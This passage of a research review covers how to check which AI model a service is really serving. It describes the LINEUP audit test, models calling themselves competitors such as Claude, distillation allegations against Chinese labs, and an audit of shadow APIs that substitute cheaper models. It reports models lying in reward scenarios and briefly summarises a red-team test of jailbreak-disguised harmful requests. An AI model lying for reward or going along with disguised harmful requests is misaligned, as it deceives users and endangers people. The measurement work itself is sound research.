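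A tester who had collected reference answers only from fresh conversations would therefore have accused honest services. The random questions flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28 per cent of long conversations, MiniMax in 53 per cent and Gemma in all of them. Pasquini and colleagues' questions flagged genuine models 35 to 100 per cent of the time, partly because the models' answers had begun to refer to the conversation. A batch comparison like Gao and colleagues' rejected each of the nine genuine models that Tian tried in 55 to 100 per cent of repetitions.

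Questions of fact were the most reliable test. Tian built a reduced version of KBF, which asks for numerical facts near the limit of what the claimed model reliably knows, such as the melting points of less familiar substances. It counts the answers that differ from the model's usual ones, allowing for the model's own inconsistency. It flagged genuine models in 3 per cent of long conversations and caught 97 per cent of substitutes after a takeover. The theory of storage capacity would predict this, since a conversation can change how a model writes but can't give it most of the obscure facts it never learned. But the test needs a stock of stable facts for each model, and it found only six for one of Tian's three candidates.

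### LINEUP: the same conversation as a reference

Tian argues that a reply depends on the conversation before it, so the reference should come from the same conversation. LINEUP, which addresses this, works like a police line-up and requires access to the maker's official service.

To audit a turn, the tester sends the full conversation up to that point, including the service's earlier replies, to the official model four times and gets four replies. A style classifier scores the service's reply and the four official ones for resemblance to the claimed model. If the service is honest and uses the same settings, its reply is a fifth draw from the same source and is equally likely to take any rank from first to last, whereas a substitute model's reply will tend to rank last.

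The test converts the place into a number,

u = (number of official replies that score lower + V) / 5,

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. For an honest service, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Last place gives a value below 0.2. An honest reply comes last one time in five, so one turn proves little. With a 5 per cent false positive rate, a single turn can never catch more than a quarter of substitutes. LINEUP therefore adds up the evidence from several turns as −2 Σ ln u and flags the session if the total over four turns exceeds 15.5, which happens 5 per cent of the time with an honest service.

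Suppose V is 0.5 in all four turns. If the service's reply comes last every time, each u is 0.1 and the total is 18.4, so the test flags the session. If the reply comes last three times and in the middle once, the total is 15.2 and the session narrowly passes.

Tian fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested LINEUP on 160 honest sessions and 240 with a substitute, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models. LINEUP flagged 5.6 per cent of the honest sessions and caught 81 per cent of the substitutes. It caught 97 per cent when either DeepSeek or GPT-6 Luna replaced Sol, but 62 per cent when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet and 57 per cent when MiniMax replaced Sol. Auditing four turns takes 16 requests to the official model, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

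LINEUP does not undo the style a substitute has copied. A plain style classifier caught 77 per cent of the same substitutes when its threshold came from honest conversations recorded at the same time with the same settings. LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need such recordings, which few testers would have. Its detection rate also fell less when Tian switched to a weaker classifier. It caught 75 per cent of substitutes, compared with 55 per cent for the fixed threshold. A variant that compares embeddings of the replies caught every substitute after four turns and flagged 5 per cent of honest sessions.

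The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the service's replies, and the test flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. The experiments covered ordinary chat with two claimed models. Tian describes coding agents as the most common use of resold access, but tested them only in a small pilot in which the tools never ran.

### What a match proves

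A flag from any of these tests is weaker evidence of a substitute model than it appears. A batch comparison can also flag compression, an added instruction or a model update. With LINEUP, the choice of score affects which changes trigger a flag. When Tian scored replies by style, harmless changes in settings triggered few flags. But when Tian used the claimed model's own probabilities, which are available for open models, a change in how randomly the service picked its words triggered a flag in every session.

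A flag is also weaker evidence when substitution is rare, as with the coin test. If one service in ten substitutes another model, LINEUP's error rates imply that about 62 per cent of flagged services are doing so. Among services flagged again in a separate session, the figure rises to about 96 per cent, assuming that errors are independent and that a dishonest service substitutes every time.

A match is weaker evidence still, because it shows only that the test found no difference with the questions and number of answers used. It is good evidence against a careless substitution, since an unmodified model from another family would usually have shown a difference, but much weaker evidence against a copy trained to resemble the target. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that small models tuned to resemble larger ones could pass representative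 identity tests while performing ordinary tasks at about a small model's level. A customer who is paying for ability has to test it separately, with hard problems or obscure facts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey identification methods in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*. They write that comparing a model's natural traits with a reference generally gives a probabilistic conclusion, while a mark that the maker embedded with a secret key gives stronger and more deliberate evidence of origin. Comparing natural traits doesn't require the maker's cooperation, but another model may share those traits.

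Inferring a model's ancestry from a resemblance is also risky. Grok's answers may have looked like ChatGPT's because its developers trained it on ChatGPT's output, or because both models learned from similar web pages. Bruckner found that a Nemotron model that Nvidia documents as a descendant of Llama gave one-word answers closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. Later training had apparently hidden its resemblance to Llama.

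Services often report how many tokens a prompt contains, and because models split text differently, the counts can serve as a fingerprint. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test based on these counts. The test made no errors on the pairs used to design it, but on new pairs it produced a usable measurement only half the time. Among the new pairs it could measure, it recognised only half of those that belonged together. The researchers concluded that matching counts show only that two services divide and package text in the same way.

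Finally, a test result applies only to the requests that the tester sampled. Using open models, Tian simulated a service that replaced a random quarter of its replies. After eight audited turns, LINEUP detected the substitution about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 78 per cent when the service replaced half.

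## Deployed models that give another assistant's name

Deployed assistants sometimes identify themselves as a competitor's model. DeepSeek V3 has called itself ChatGPT. Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot AI, has answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has named DeepSeek as its maker when asked in Chinese. People often treat such replies as proof that one company trained its model on another's answers. The replies can also cause impersonation, because a user who reads "I'm Claude" may believe it.

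### How often models get their names wrong

Four counts from 2026 differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. *Just Ask*, which tested 41 models in January, used the narrowest definition. It counted a model as confused only if the model claimed a different developer, not if it named the wrong product from the right company. Eleven models qualified, and five of them named OpenAI. When the researchers questioned the eleven again in other ways, six never named their real developer, two named it some of the time, and three corrected themselves after being told which service address they were running at.

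*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a post from March, tested 102 models with 56 requests each. These were questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, plus a few greetings. A program searched the models' answers and written reasoning for the names of other models and companies, and one match was enough to put a model on the list. In its reasoning, DeepSeek V3 had written that it should respond "As ChatGPT". The post's opening gives 36 such models and its results give 38, which fits better with the 64 it describes as consistent. Either number may overstate how many models users would notice giving another name, because a search for names can mistake a denial for a claim and users don't always see a model's reasoning.

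The two later counts are larger. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* covers 190 models, each asked eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. Another model extracted the name from each of the 320 answers per model. In its *Data Explorer*, ZenMux, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports 50,700 answers in ten languages from 48 models, including some released in autumn 2026.

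| Count | Models | What counted as a wrong name | Models wrong at least once | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Ask* | 41 | Another developer | 11 (27%) | Not reported |
| March sweep | 102 | Another model or company, in the answer or the reasoning | 36 or 38 (35–37%) | Not reported |
| Later sweep | 190 | A name outside the model's own family | About 60% | About 8% |
| ZenMux | 48 | Another company | 26 (54%) | 8.2% |

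The share of models that give a wrong name at least once depends heavily on how many questions each one gets. If a model gives a wrong name in 1 per cent of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong name is about 43 per cent in 56 answers and about 96 per cent in 320. Much of the increase between the March sweep and the later one could come from the extra questions.

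Most models rarely give a wrong name. In the 190-model sweep, the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers, although the average was about 8 per cent. In ZenMux's figures, wrong names are also concentrated in a few models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Meituan's LongCat 2.5 preview and Tencent's Hy3 preview produced about 55 per cent of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI as its maker in 77.1 per cent of its answers, compared with 2.2 per cent for the earlier V4 Flash.

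How often a model gives the wrong name also depends on the language. Tencent's model identified itself correctly in 98.2 per cent of its answers in Simplified Chinese and 0.9 per cent of those in French. Its developers may have taught it its name mainly in Chinese. Across the 190 models, wrong names were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Leading questions also produce false claims. The experimenters who tested the 190 models also asked models "Are you X?" for ten real assistants and three invented ones, and the models accepted the name Qwen most readily.

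These counts are for models without their usual instructions. Both sweeps excluded hosting services that add hidden text to each request, since that text may supply a name. Finished products normally include such instructions, so their users should see fewer wrong names than these counts suggest.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026, and users soon reported that it sometimes called itself Claude. Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this on 17 July. Using no system prompt, they asked K3 directly ten times who it was. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. They tested the same service again on 20 July. K3 called itself Kimi in all ten answers to the direct question, and it did not name Claude in any of 40 answers under four sets of conditions.

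Chance can't plausibly explain the change. Ten answers are too few to estimate the original rate precisely, but 4 out of 10 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 17 per cent. Even at 17 per cent, 40 answers in a row without Claude would occur less than once in a thousand attempts. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. The company had a reason to act quickly, since respondents to the 2024 survey by Li and colleagues were more put off by a wrong name than by ordinary mistakes.

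A change on the servers as small as a line of hidden instructions could stop K3 from using Claude's name without altering anything K3 had learned, so anyone who first tested the model on 20 July would have missed the episode.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, separately tested K3 and other models at about the same time. K3 reportedly called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, while the comparison models, from the Qwen and GPT families, never did so in 48 answers each. This makes it less likely that the questions prompted the name Claude. However, most of K3's wrong answers came from a single wording, so the figure of about 15 per cent that circulated afterwards depends on which questions Greenblatt used. A different set could have given a rate close to zero or far higher.

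Another of Greenblatt's results is harder to explain. When he wrote the opening of K3's reply and let the model finish it, K3 produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, the dated label programmers use to request a particular version of Claude. Genuine Claude models do not give these labels when asked about themselves. Some commentators concluded that Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's replies and also on records of requests to Claude, which contain the labels.

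K3 could also have learned the labels from public web pages. Programmers copy them into code that they publish, and a model trained in 2026 could have read many examples. Claude would be less likely to know its own label, because developers collect most of a model's training text before they release the model. But OpenAI's labels are also common in public code, so a model that learned from it should produce those too, and K3 reportedly produced only Claude's. That could be because Moonshot trained K3 to avoid OpenAI's name in particular. Greenblatt found that when K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company it should not claim as its maker, it named OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic.

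The labels also make it less likely that the answers really came from Claude, because Claude would not have given those labels. The possibility comes from Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude.

### Telling a model that it is Claude

The MATS researchers also wanted to know whether a model that uses Claude's name behaves like Claude. They started from the persona account by Marks and colleagues, in which a model learns many characters and the context selects one. Training on many of Claude's answers might teach a model Claude as a separate character, in which case the instruction "You are Claude" should change how the model behaves. If the model had learned only the name, the instruction should change only the name it gives. A third possibility is that Claude's answers had blended into the model's ordinary manner, leaving no separate character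 for the instruction to bring out.

The researchers tested seven models: GLM 5.2 (from the Chinese company Zhipu), Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For each test they changed the one line of the system prompt that assigned the model an identity. They then asked about its identity and six subjects that the Chinese government restricts, and set up five situations in which a lie would earn a reward. Another model judged the answers, and a second model rechecked some of its verdicts.

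Most models accepted whatever name they were given. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and assigned identity, the model adopted the new name at least 90 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten attempts. But Kimi K3, which had sometimes called itself Claude without being instructed to, agreed only five times out of ten when told that it was Claude.

With no system prompt, GLM 5.2 always identified itself as GLM and gave uncensored answers to 17 per cent of the questions on restricted subjects. When it was told "You are Claude", it gave uncensored answers to 85 per cent of them, and its rate of lying in the reward scenarios fell from between 63 and 69 per cent to 22 per cent. Both changes brought it closer to the real Claude, which answered more than 95 per cent of the restricted questions and almost never lied in the reward scenarios.

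Further tests showed that Claude's name was not the main factor. Telling GLM that it was ChatGPT, GLM or a helpful assistant reduced lying to between 20 and 40 per cent, and a prompt containing only the date reduced it to 43 per cent. GLM seems to have lied most when nothing in the prompt suggested that it was working as an assistant. On the restricted subjects, GLM gave uncensored answers 62 to 81 per cent of the time when the prompt placed its developer in the West, and 27 per cent of the time when the prompt placed its developer in Beijing.

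Word choice is better evidence of a distinct Claude character. The researchers picked four habits by hand and counted how many answers in the lying scenarios showed each one.

| Model and instruction | Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | Word "genuinely" | Phrase "I appreciate" | Long dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
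| GLM 5.2, no instruction | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2, told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3, no instruction | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3, told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When told that it was Claude, GLM used two of Claude's real habits much more often, though still less often than Claude. It also adopted two habits that Sonnet almost never showed in these scenarios. The researchers think GLM had learned a stereotype of how Claude talks. The imitation might convince a reader who only vaguely remembers Claude, but anyone who compared GLM's answers with Sonnet's in the same scenarios could tell them apart by their use of dashes alone.

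Kimi K3 lied in at most 1 per cent of attempts, whether or not the prompt said that it was Claude, and its choice of words stayed almost the same. K3 has to write out its reasoning before answering, which might have explained its honesty, but GLM still lied often when the researchers tested it with reasoning switched on. The requests on restricted subjects gave no information about K3's character, because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of the 48 before they reached the model.

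The researchers concluded that any material from Claude had merged into K3's single default manner. The results also fit the simpler explanation that K3 learned little specific to Claude. Its safety behaviour resembled GPT-5.2's as much as Claude's, it used Claude's characteristic openings about an eighth as often as Sonnet, and its use of dashes matched GPT-5.2's. K3's answers to personality questionnaires were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet's on seven of eight traits. GLM's answers were nearly as close, apparently because well-behaved assistants answer such questionnaires in much the same way.

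Desai and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about K3's style, since their best detectors usually misclassified its texts as Claude's. Desai's team used fiction and journalism, while the MATS researchers examined short replies to people who wanted a lie, so a copy could pass as Claude in fiction and fail in a difficult conversation. The MATS researchers also compared K3 with only one version of Claude, and habits such as the use of dashes can differ between versions.

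### What the companies are said to have taken

Allegations that Chinese companies distilled American models rest mainly on account records, which are separate evidence from the names in models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to requests and the infrastructure they used. According to the announcement, details in some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The announcement describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

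The alleged campaigns concentrated on Claude's skills. MiniMax's exchanges, over 13 million of them, focused on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered the same skills plus data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges, but some of its requests were unusual. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to grade other answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. It also asked for politically acceptable versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders.

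A company that wanted its model to pass as Claude would have had little use for most of this material. It would have collected ordinary conversations, in which Claude's manner is clearest, and left Claude's name in them. Moonshot sells its assistant as Kimi and gains nothing when Kimi introduces itself as a competitor's product. If distillation did lead K3 to call itself Claude, that was most likely an unwanted side effect.

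In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, of extracting 28 million Claude responses, well over the total for the three companies in February, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). On 22 July, a week after K3's launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and US officials said that it had covertly distilled models including Claude Fable 5. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web.

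In ZenMux's figures, the models that most often call themselves Claude do not come from the companies with the largest alleged distillation campaigns, which suggests that distillation is not the main reason for wrong names. MiniMax's three models named Anthropic in between 0.1 and 3.6 per cent of their answers, and Moonshot's two models and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max never did. The highest rates belonged to Meituan's LongCat (41.2 per cent) and Tencent's Hy3 (29.2 per cent), and Anthropic's February report names neither company.

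This comparison is only a rough check. A developer can hide the effect by training a model thoroughly on its own name, and these models may have learned from different material than the exchanges Anthropic recorded. Meituan or Tencent could also have used Claude's answers without Anthropic noticing, or bought a collection that someone else had made. But the mismatch shows that the names the models give can't be used to rank companies by how much they distilled.

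### Replies and doubts

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the company's most direct reply. Xian's sarcastic post pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot 15 days to train a leading model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

If those dates are right, K3 is unlikely to have learned most of its abilities from Fable 5. Pre-training a model of K3's size and preparing it for release takes far longer than two weeks, although a company could still add a competitor's answers late in training. Xian's argument does not apply to Anthropic's February accusation. The exchanges in that report took place months earlier and involved older versions of Claude, so Moonshot had plenty of time to use them.

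Several AI experts also criticised the US officials' claims, calling them "political" and "reckless". According to Shen, some said the officials had given no justification for the accusation, and others argued that distillation is not theft because no one holds copyright in a model's output. The first objection was a fair description of the public record on Fable 5. The second is a legal dispute, and K3 could have learned from Claude whichever side is right.

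*On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a long review of the model, treats distillation from Claude as one of several causes of K3's strong results, along with its larger size and a focus on doing well in published tests. According to the review, K3 sometimes claims to be Claude, but not usually.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes the July 2026 experiment in which models trained on Claude's answers called themselves Claude even after the experimenters had removed every mention of the name. This result weakens an argument from some commentators, who doubted that a company distilling Claude would leave such an obvious clue. They argued that the company could replace Claude's name with "Kimi" throughout the training material, so the name's survival suggests that it came from somewhere else.

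### Claude as a test of the inference

Claude's answers are the clearest reason not to treat a wrong name as proof that a model was trained on another's outputs. When asked its name in the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in Chinese that it was ChatGPT. When asked which company developed it, it said DeepSeek. By the reasoning many people applied to Kimi, Anthropic must have trained Claude on both competitors' answers. Few people believe this, and one reader of the post called it extremely unlikely.

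*Who do LLMs self-identify as* reports that Sonnet 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rates through Anthropic's own service as through two other companies, so the fault does not come from a reseller secretly replacing Claude with DeepSeek. Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, and did so significantly more often when Google hosted it, so the computers and software that run a model can affect the name it gives.

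A likely explanation is that much of the assistant-written text on Chinese web pages probably comes from DeepSeek, so a model that has not reliably learned its own name in Chinese may give the name that appears most often there. ZenMux's test may show a similar effect in French. Sonnet 4.6 identified itself correctly in every Chinese answer but failed to do so in 18 of 110 French ones, and across all languages it named Mistral, a French company, about 18 times. The published totals do not break down the Mistral answers by language, so the match could be a coincidence.

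A comment on the March post makes the same point about older models. Some models whose training text predates ChatGPT call themselves Siri or Alexa when their developers have not taught them a name, though nobody thinks they were distilled from Siri. Having learned to behave like an assistant, such a model uses a name from its training text.

Open models provide more direct evidence. When the July experimenters questioned OLMo-3-32B before it had any training as an assistant, it claimed to be GPT in 25.6 per cent of its answers, and Claude and DeepSeek in 4.0 per cent each. In late 2024 and early 2025, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used prompts meant to get past whatever developers had taught their models about their identity, and recorded how often each model claimed to be another known system. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B did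 so in 21.1 per cent of attempts and the finished assistant in none. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was 28.8 per cent for the base version and 8.2 per cent for the assistant.

Lee and colleagues interpreted a high rate of false names as a sign of distillation and concluded that base models were more heavily distilled than finished ones. But a finished assistant contains everything its base model learned, so later training can't have undone any distillation. It probably taught the model a name to use instead of those it had learned from the web. Their two measures also gave conflicting results. Of the 11 models they compared with GPT-4o, the finished Llama 3.1 70B gave the least similar answers, although its base version had the highest rate of false names among the base models.

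A model could come to call itself Claude in at least four ways. Its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers. Its pre-training text may have included many conversations with Claude that people had posted online. It may have learned Claude's manner from another model or dataset derived from Claude. Or its developer may have trained it not to say "ChatGPT", which would leave Claude as the next most familiar name. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

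Some patterns of wrong names are more informative than others. Claude gives wrong names only in certain languages, and those names come from several companies. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* reports that about 95 to 100 per cent of the wrong names given by Kimi K2 and K2.5 were Claude. A small model called Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88 per cent of its answers, but they were spread over more than a dozen assistants, so it seems to have no settled identity.

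Consistently giving one name isn't enough to show distillation, though, because finished versions of OLMo name ChatGPT as consistently as Kimi named Claude. In the July experiment, OLMo-3-32B often called itself GPT even after training only on answers written by people, so web text can produce a steady preference for one name without distillation. ChatGPT is by far the most discussed assistant in OLMo's training text and probably in most other collections, so a model that picked up its name from the web should usually say ChatGPT, at least in English.

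Kimi's tendency to call itself Claude rather than ChatGPT departs from that pattern, which is a better reason to suspect distillation than the wrong name alone. It still isn't conclusive, because Moonshot may have trained Kimi not to call itself ChatGPT without doing the same for Claude. K3 often reminds itself not to say that OpenAI made it, which suggests that something like this happened.

A rough calculation shows how much a wrong name should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a developer did or did not train on Claude's answers, and that 30 per cent of models trained on those answers would sometimes use Claude's name, compared with 10 per cent of other models. Seeing the name would raise the probability of distillation from 50 to 75 per cent. Not seeing it would lower the probability only to about 44 per cent, because most distilled models would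 also give the right name. The 30 and 10 per cent figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones across deployed models. Measuring them would require a set of commercial models whose training material is known.

The evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers for training includes account records that Anthropic describes, which do not depend on anything K3 said. If Anthropic's description is accurate, these records are much stronger evidence than the name K3 gave, and K3's behaviour in July adds a little more. For Meituan's LongCat, the name is the main public clue, and a cautious observer would not accuse the company on that basis.

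The same weakness affects customers checking whether a reseller is giving them the model they paid for. In ZenMux's test, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to identify itself in about a third of its 110 answers in Simplified Chinese. It gave so few wrong answers in other languages that at least 16 of those Chinese answers must have named DeepSeek. If the answers were independent, a customer who asked five times would have a better than even chance of seeing DeepSeek's name at least once, even from an honest reseller. A dishonest reseller could easily avoid suspicion by adding one line of instructions telling a cheaper model to call itself Claude.

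Developers are also removing this evidence from their models' answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon all named the right company in every answer ZenMux collected, in all ten languages.

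## Services that offer one AI under another's name

What a model calls itself is weak evidence of what it is, so anyone who wants to know what an unofficial reseller delivers has to buy its answers and test them. After a wider search for the services researchers use, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with three shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*.

The study defined a shadow API as a service that sold access to companies' proprietary models using its own credentials, got round the makers' regional restrictions and did not publish where it sent customers' requests. This excludes Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, a documented sales channel, and OpenRouter, which discloses its suppliers. People have ordinary reasons to buy from a shadow API. For example, OpenAI does not sell direct access in China, Russia or Iran, and a student may not be able to afford official prices.

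### How many researchers use shadow APIs

The team began with 2,113 papers with public code, accepted in 2024 at ICLR or ACL, two leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. The code for 92 of these papers called a commercial language model, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API to do so. The researchers then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for the web addresses of those APIs. They found more projects and services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. By 6 December 2025 they had listed 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

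The 187 papers don't show how common the practice is, because the search looked only for papers that used shadow APIs. The count of 21 projects out of 92 is a better guide, but it covers only two conferences in one year. The code also shows only which address a project was set up to call, so some published results may have come from an official service. Zhang and colleagues did not name the papers or treat the researchers as guilty of misconduct, since the field had no rule that researchers should check which model was answering.

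Customers usually know very little about the seller. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid registration with the Chinese authorities as an internet content provider. Eleven used OneAPI, free software that gathers access to many companies' models and redistributes it, or a program derived from OneAPI. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so nobody can now repeat an experiment that relied on them.

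### How accuracy compared with the official services

For closer testing, the researchers chose three popular services, which the paper calls A, E and H, and bought access to the same eight models through each: three by OpenAI, three by Google and two by DeepSeek. This gave 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one service. Between September and December 2025, the researchers sent the same questions, with the same settings, to each endpoint and to the model's official service, and averaged the results of three runs.

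On competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions, services E, H and A were less accurate than the official services by an average of 2.64, 6.46 and 9.81 percentage points, respectively. Some individual gaps were far larger. Service A's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below Google's on the mathematics problems, and its version of DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 38.89 points below DeepSeek's.

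The largest drop came on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of the questions correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, and an average of 36.95 per cent when they bought it from the three shadow APIs. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to move from a hospital that can't handle high-risk pregnancies. The right answer was to treat her and transfer her after a written request, and Google's service chose it in all three runs. All three shadow APIs chose the same wrong answer every time.

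Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.10 to 42.73 points below its official version on a test of legal reasoning. Across the medical and legal tests, the three services averaged 14.75 to 16.96 points below the official ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for nearly all of that gap, lowering a service's average by 14 to 15 points if each combination of the three models and two tests counts equally. The other two models mostly stayed close to their official versions, although DeepSeek-Chat scored 9.98 points lower on the legal test at service A.

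### Which models seemed to be answering

Zhang and colleagues then added newer models to the reference list of LLMmap, the test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and ran it on the endpoints. Eleven of the 24 most closely matched a model other than the one being sold. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did.

| Model on sale | Service | Closest match | How the match differs |
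|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Small open model from Zhipu |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open model from Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B | Small open model from Google |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Same company, without the reasoning step |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Earlier model from the same company |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer model from the same company |
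| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger model from the same company |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger model from the same company |

Six of the 11 mismatches fit the obvious fraud, in which a customer pays for one model and gets a cheaper or weaker one. In four others, the test matched the endpoint to a newer or larger model than the one on sale, which a seller trying to save money would have no clear reason to supply. The seller's own supplier may have moved to a newer version, or the test may have confused closely related models. A quarter of the endpoints is therefore a better estimate of apparent downgrades than 45.83 per cent.

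Chance errors in the test are unlikely to explain all the mismatches. The researchers checked LLMmap on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three deliberately running a substitute model. The test wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutes 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The real false-alarm rate may be higher, because these honest endpoints had no reseller's software between the model and the tester.

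The team also used Gao and colleagues' test, which compares two batches of answers without trying to name the model. On the mathematics answers, it agreed with LLMmap on 22 of the 24 endpoints, flagging ten of the 11 mismatches and only one of the other 13. The two tests agreed less well on the science questions, where the batch comparison flagged every endpoint at service A, including three that LLMmap had matched to the right model. The 2024 results showed that this comparison also reacts to harmless changes in how a service runs a model.

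Even where both tests found a difference, they may not have identified the substitute. The models that services A and E offered as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, but they scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have come that close. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, it solved 3.33 per cent of these problems, and the official GPT-4o mini solved 14.44 per cent.

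Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tests, but a wrong identification seems more likely here. LLMmap returns the nearest model on its list even when none is close, and these two endpoints were much further from their matches (20.88 and 23.50) than the official GPT-5 was from its own reference (13.14). The services may also have sent different requests to different models. The answers evidently didn't come from GPT-5 as OpenAI serves it, but their source is unknown.

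### The genuine model with worse answers

By contrast, LLMmap matched Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model at all three services, so its loss of accuracy, the steepest in the study, is not evidence of substitution. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited to save money, which would leave its style intact. They add that a service can also spoil a genuine model's answers by cutting off inputs or secretly changing the question.

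The three services scored within about 0.7 points of one another on the medical test, and each gave the same answer as Google's service about half the time. These similarities suggest a common cause. The three may share a supplier or handle this model in the same way. Something in the test set-up could also have affected every unofficial service alike, for instance if none of them applied a setting that Google's service applies. Zhang and colleagues say that performance figures alone can't establish the cause.

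A patient or lawyer who relied on these answers would be equally badly served whichever explanation is right. But a customer who checked the model's identity with a style or fingerprint test would have found nothing wrong.

A cheap substitute can look adequate on some tasks. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93 per cent and GPT-4o mini 44.61 per cent, a gap of 1.68 points. A customer who tried service H's "GPT-4o mini" on such questions would probably have seen nothing wrong. On the harder mathematics problems, the gap was 11.11 points. Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary open model, and the study gives no sign that anyone had trained it to resemble GPT-4o mini for this purpose.

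Across all 24 endpoints, a fingerprint mismatch did not predict how much accuracy a model lost. When the researchers excluded the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, a mismatch was associated with a further loss of 7.72 points, a borderline statistically significant result. They also found no link between a service's price and its accuracy, and concluded that paying more does not protect a customer. But with only three sellers and 24 endpoints, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link, so it is safer to say that nobody has shown price to be a useful guide.

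### Safety behaviour

The audit also provides some of the little evidence available on how such services respond to dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues took 150 harmful requests from two standard collections, disguised them using four known techniques for getting past a model's refusals, and had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. They tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat.

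The results went in both directions. With one technique, GPT-5 mini from service A scored 0.04 on the first collection, compared with 0.02 for OpenAI's service, and 0.05 on the second, compared with 0.01. Service A's scores were two and five times as high, but all four scores were very small. On the first collection, which has 100 requests, the difference equals about two fully harmful answers. Showing that service A was less safe would take many more requests.

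Gemini 2.5 Flash differed more. Its answers from the shadow APIs scored lower for harm than those from Google's service with every technique. With the most effective one, Google's service scored 0.90 on the first collection and 0.95 on the second, while the three shadow APIs scored about 0.67 and 0.82. The lower scores may not mean better protection. The scoring rewards useful answers as well as willing ones, and the same endpoints got most of the medical questions wrong, so the model may have complied just as often but done the harmful tasks badly.

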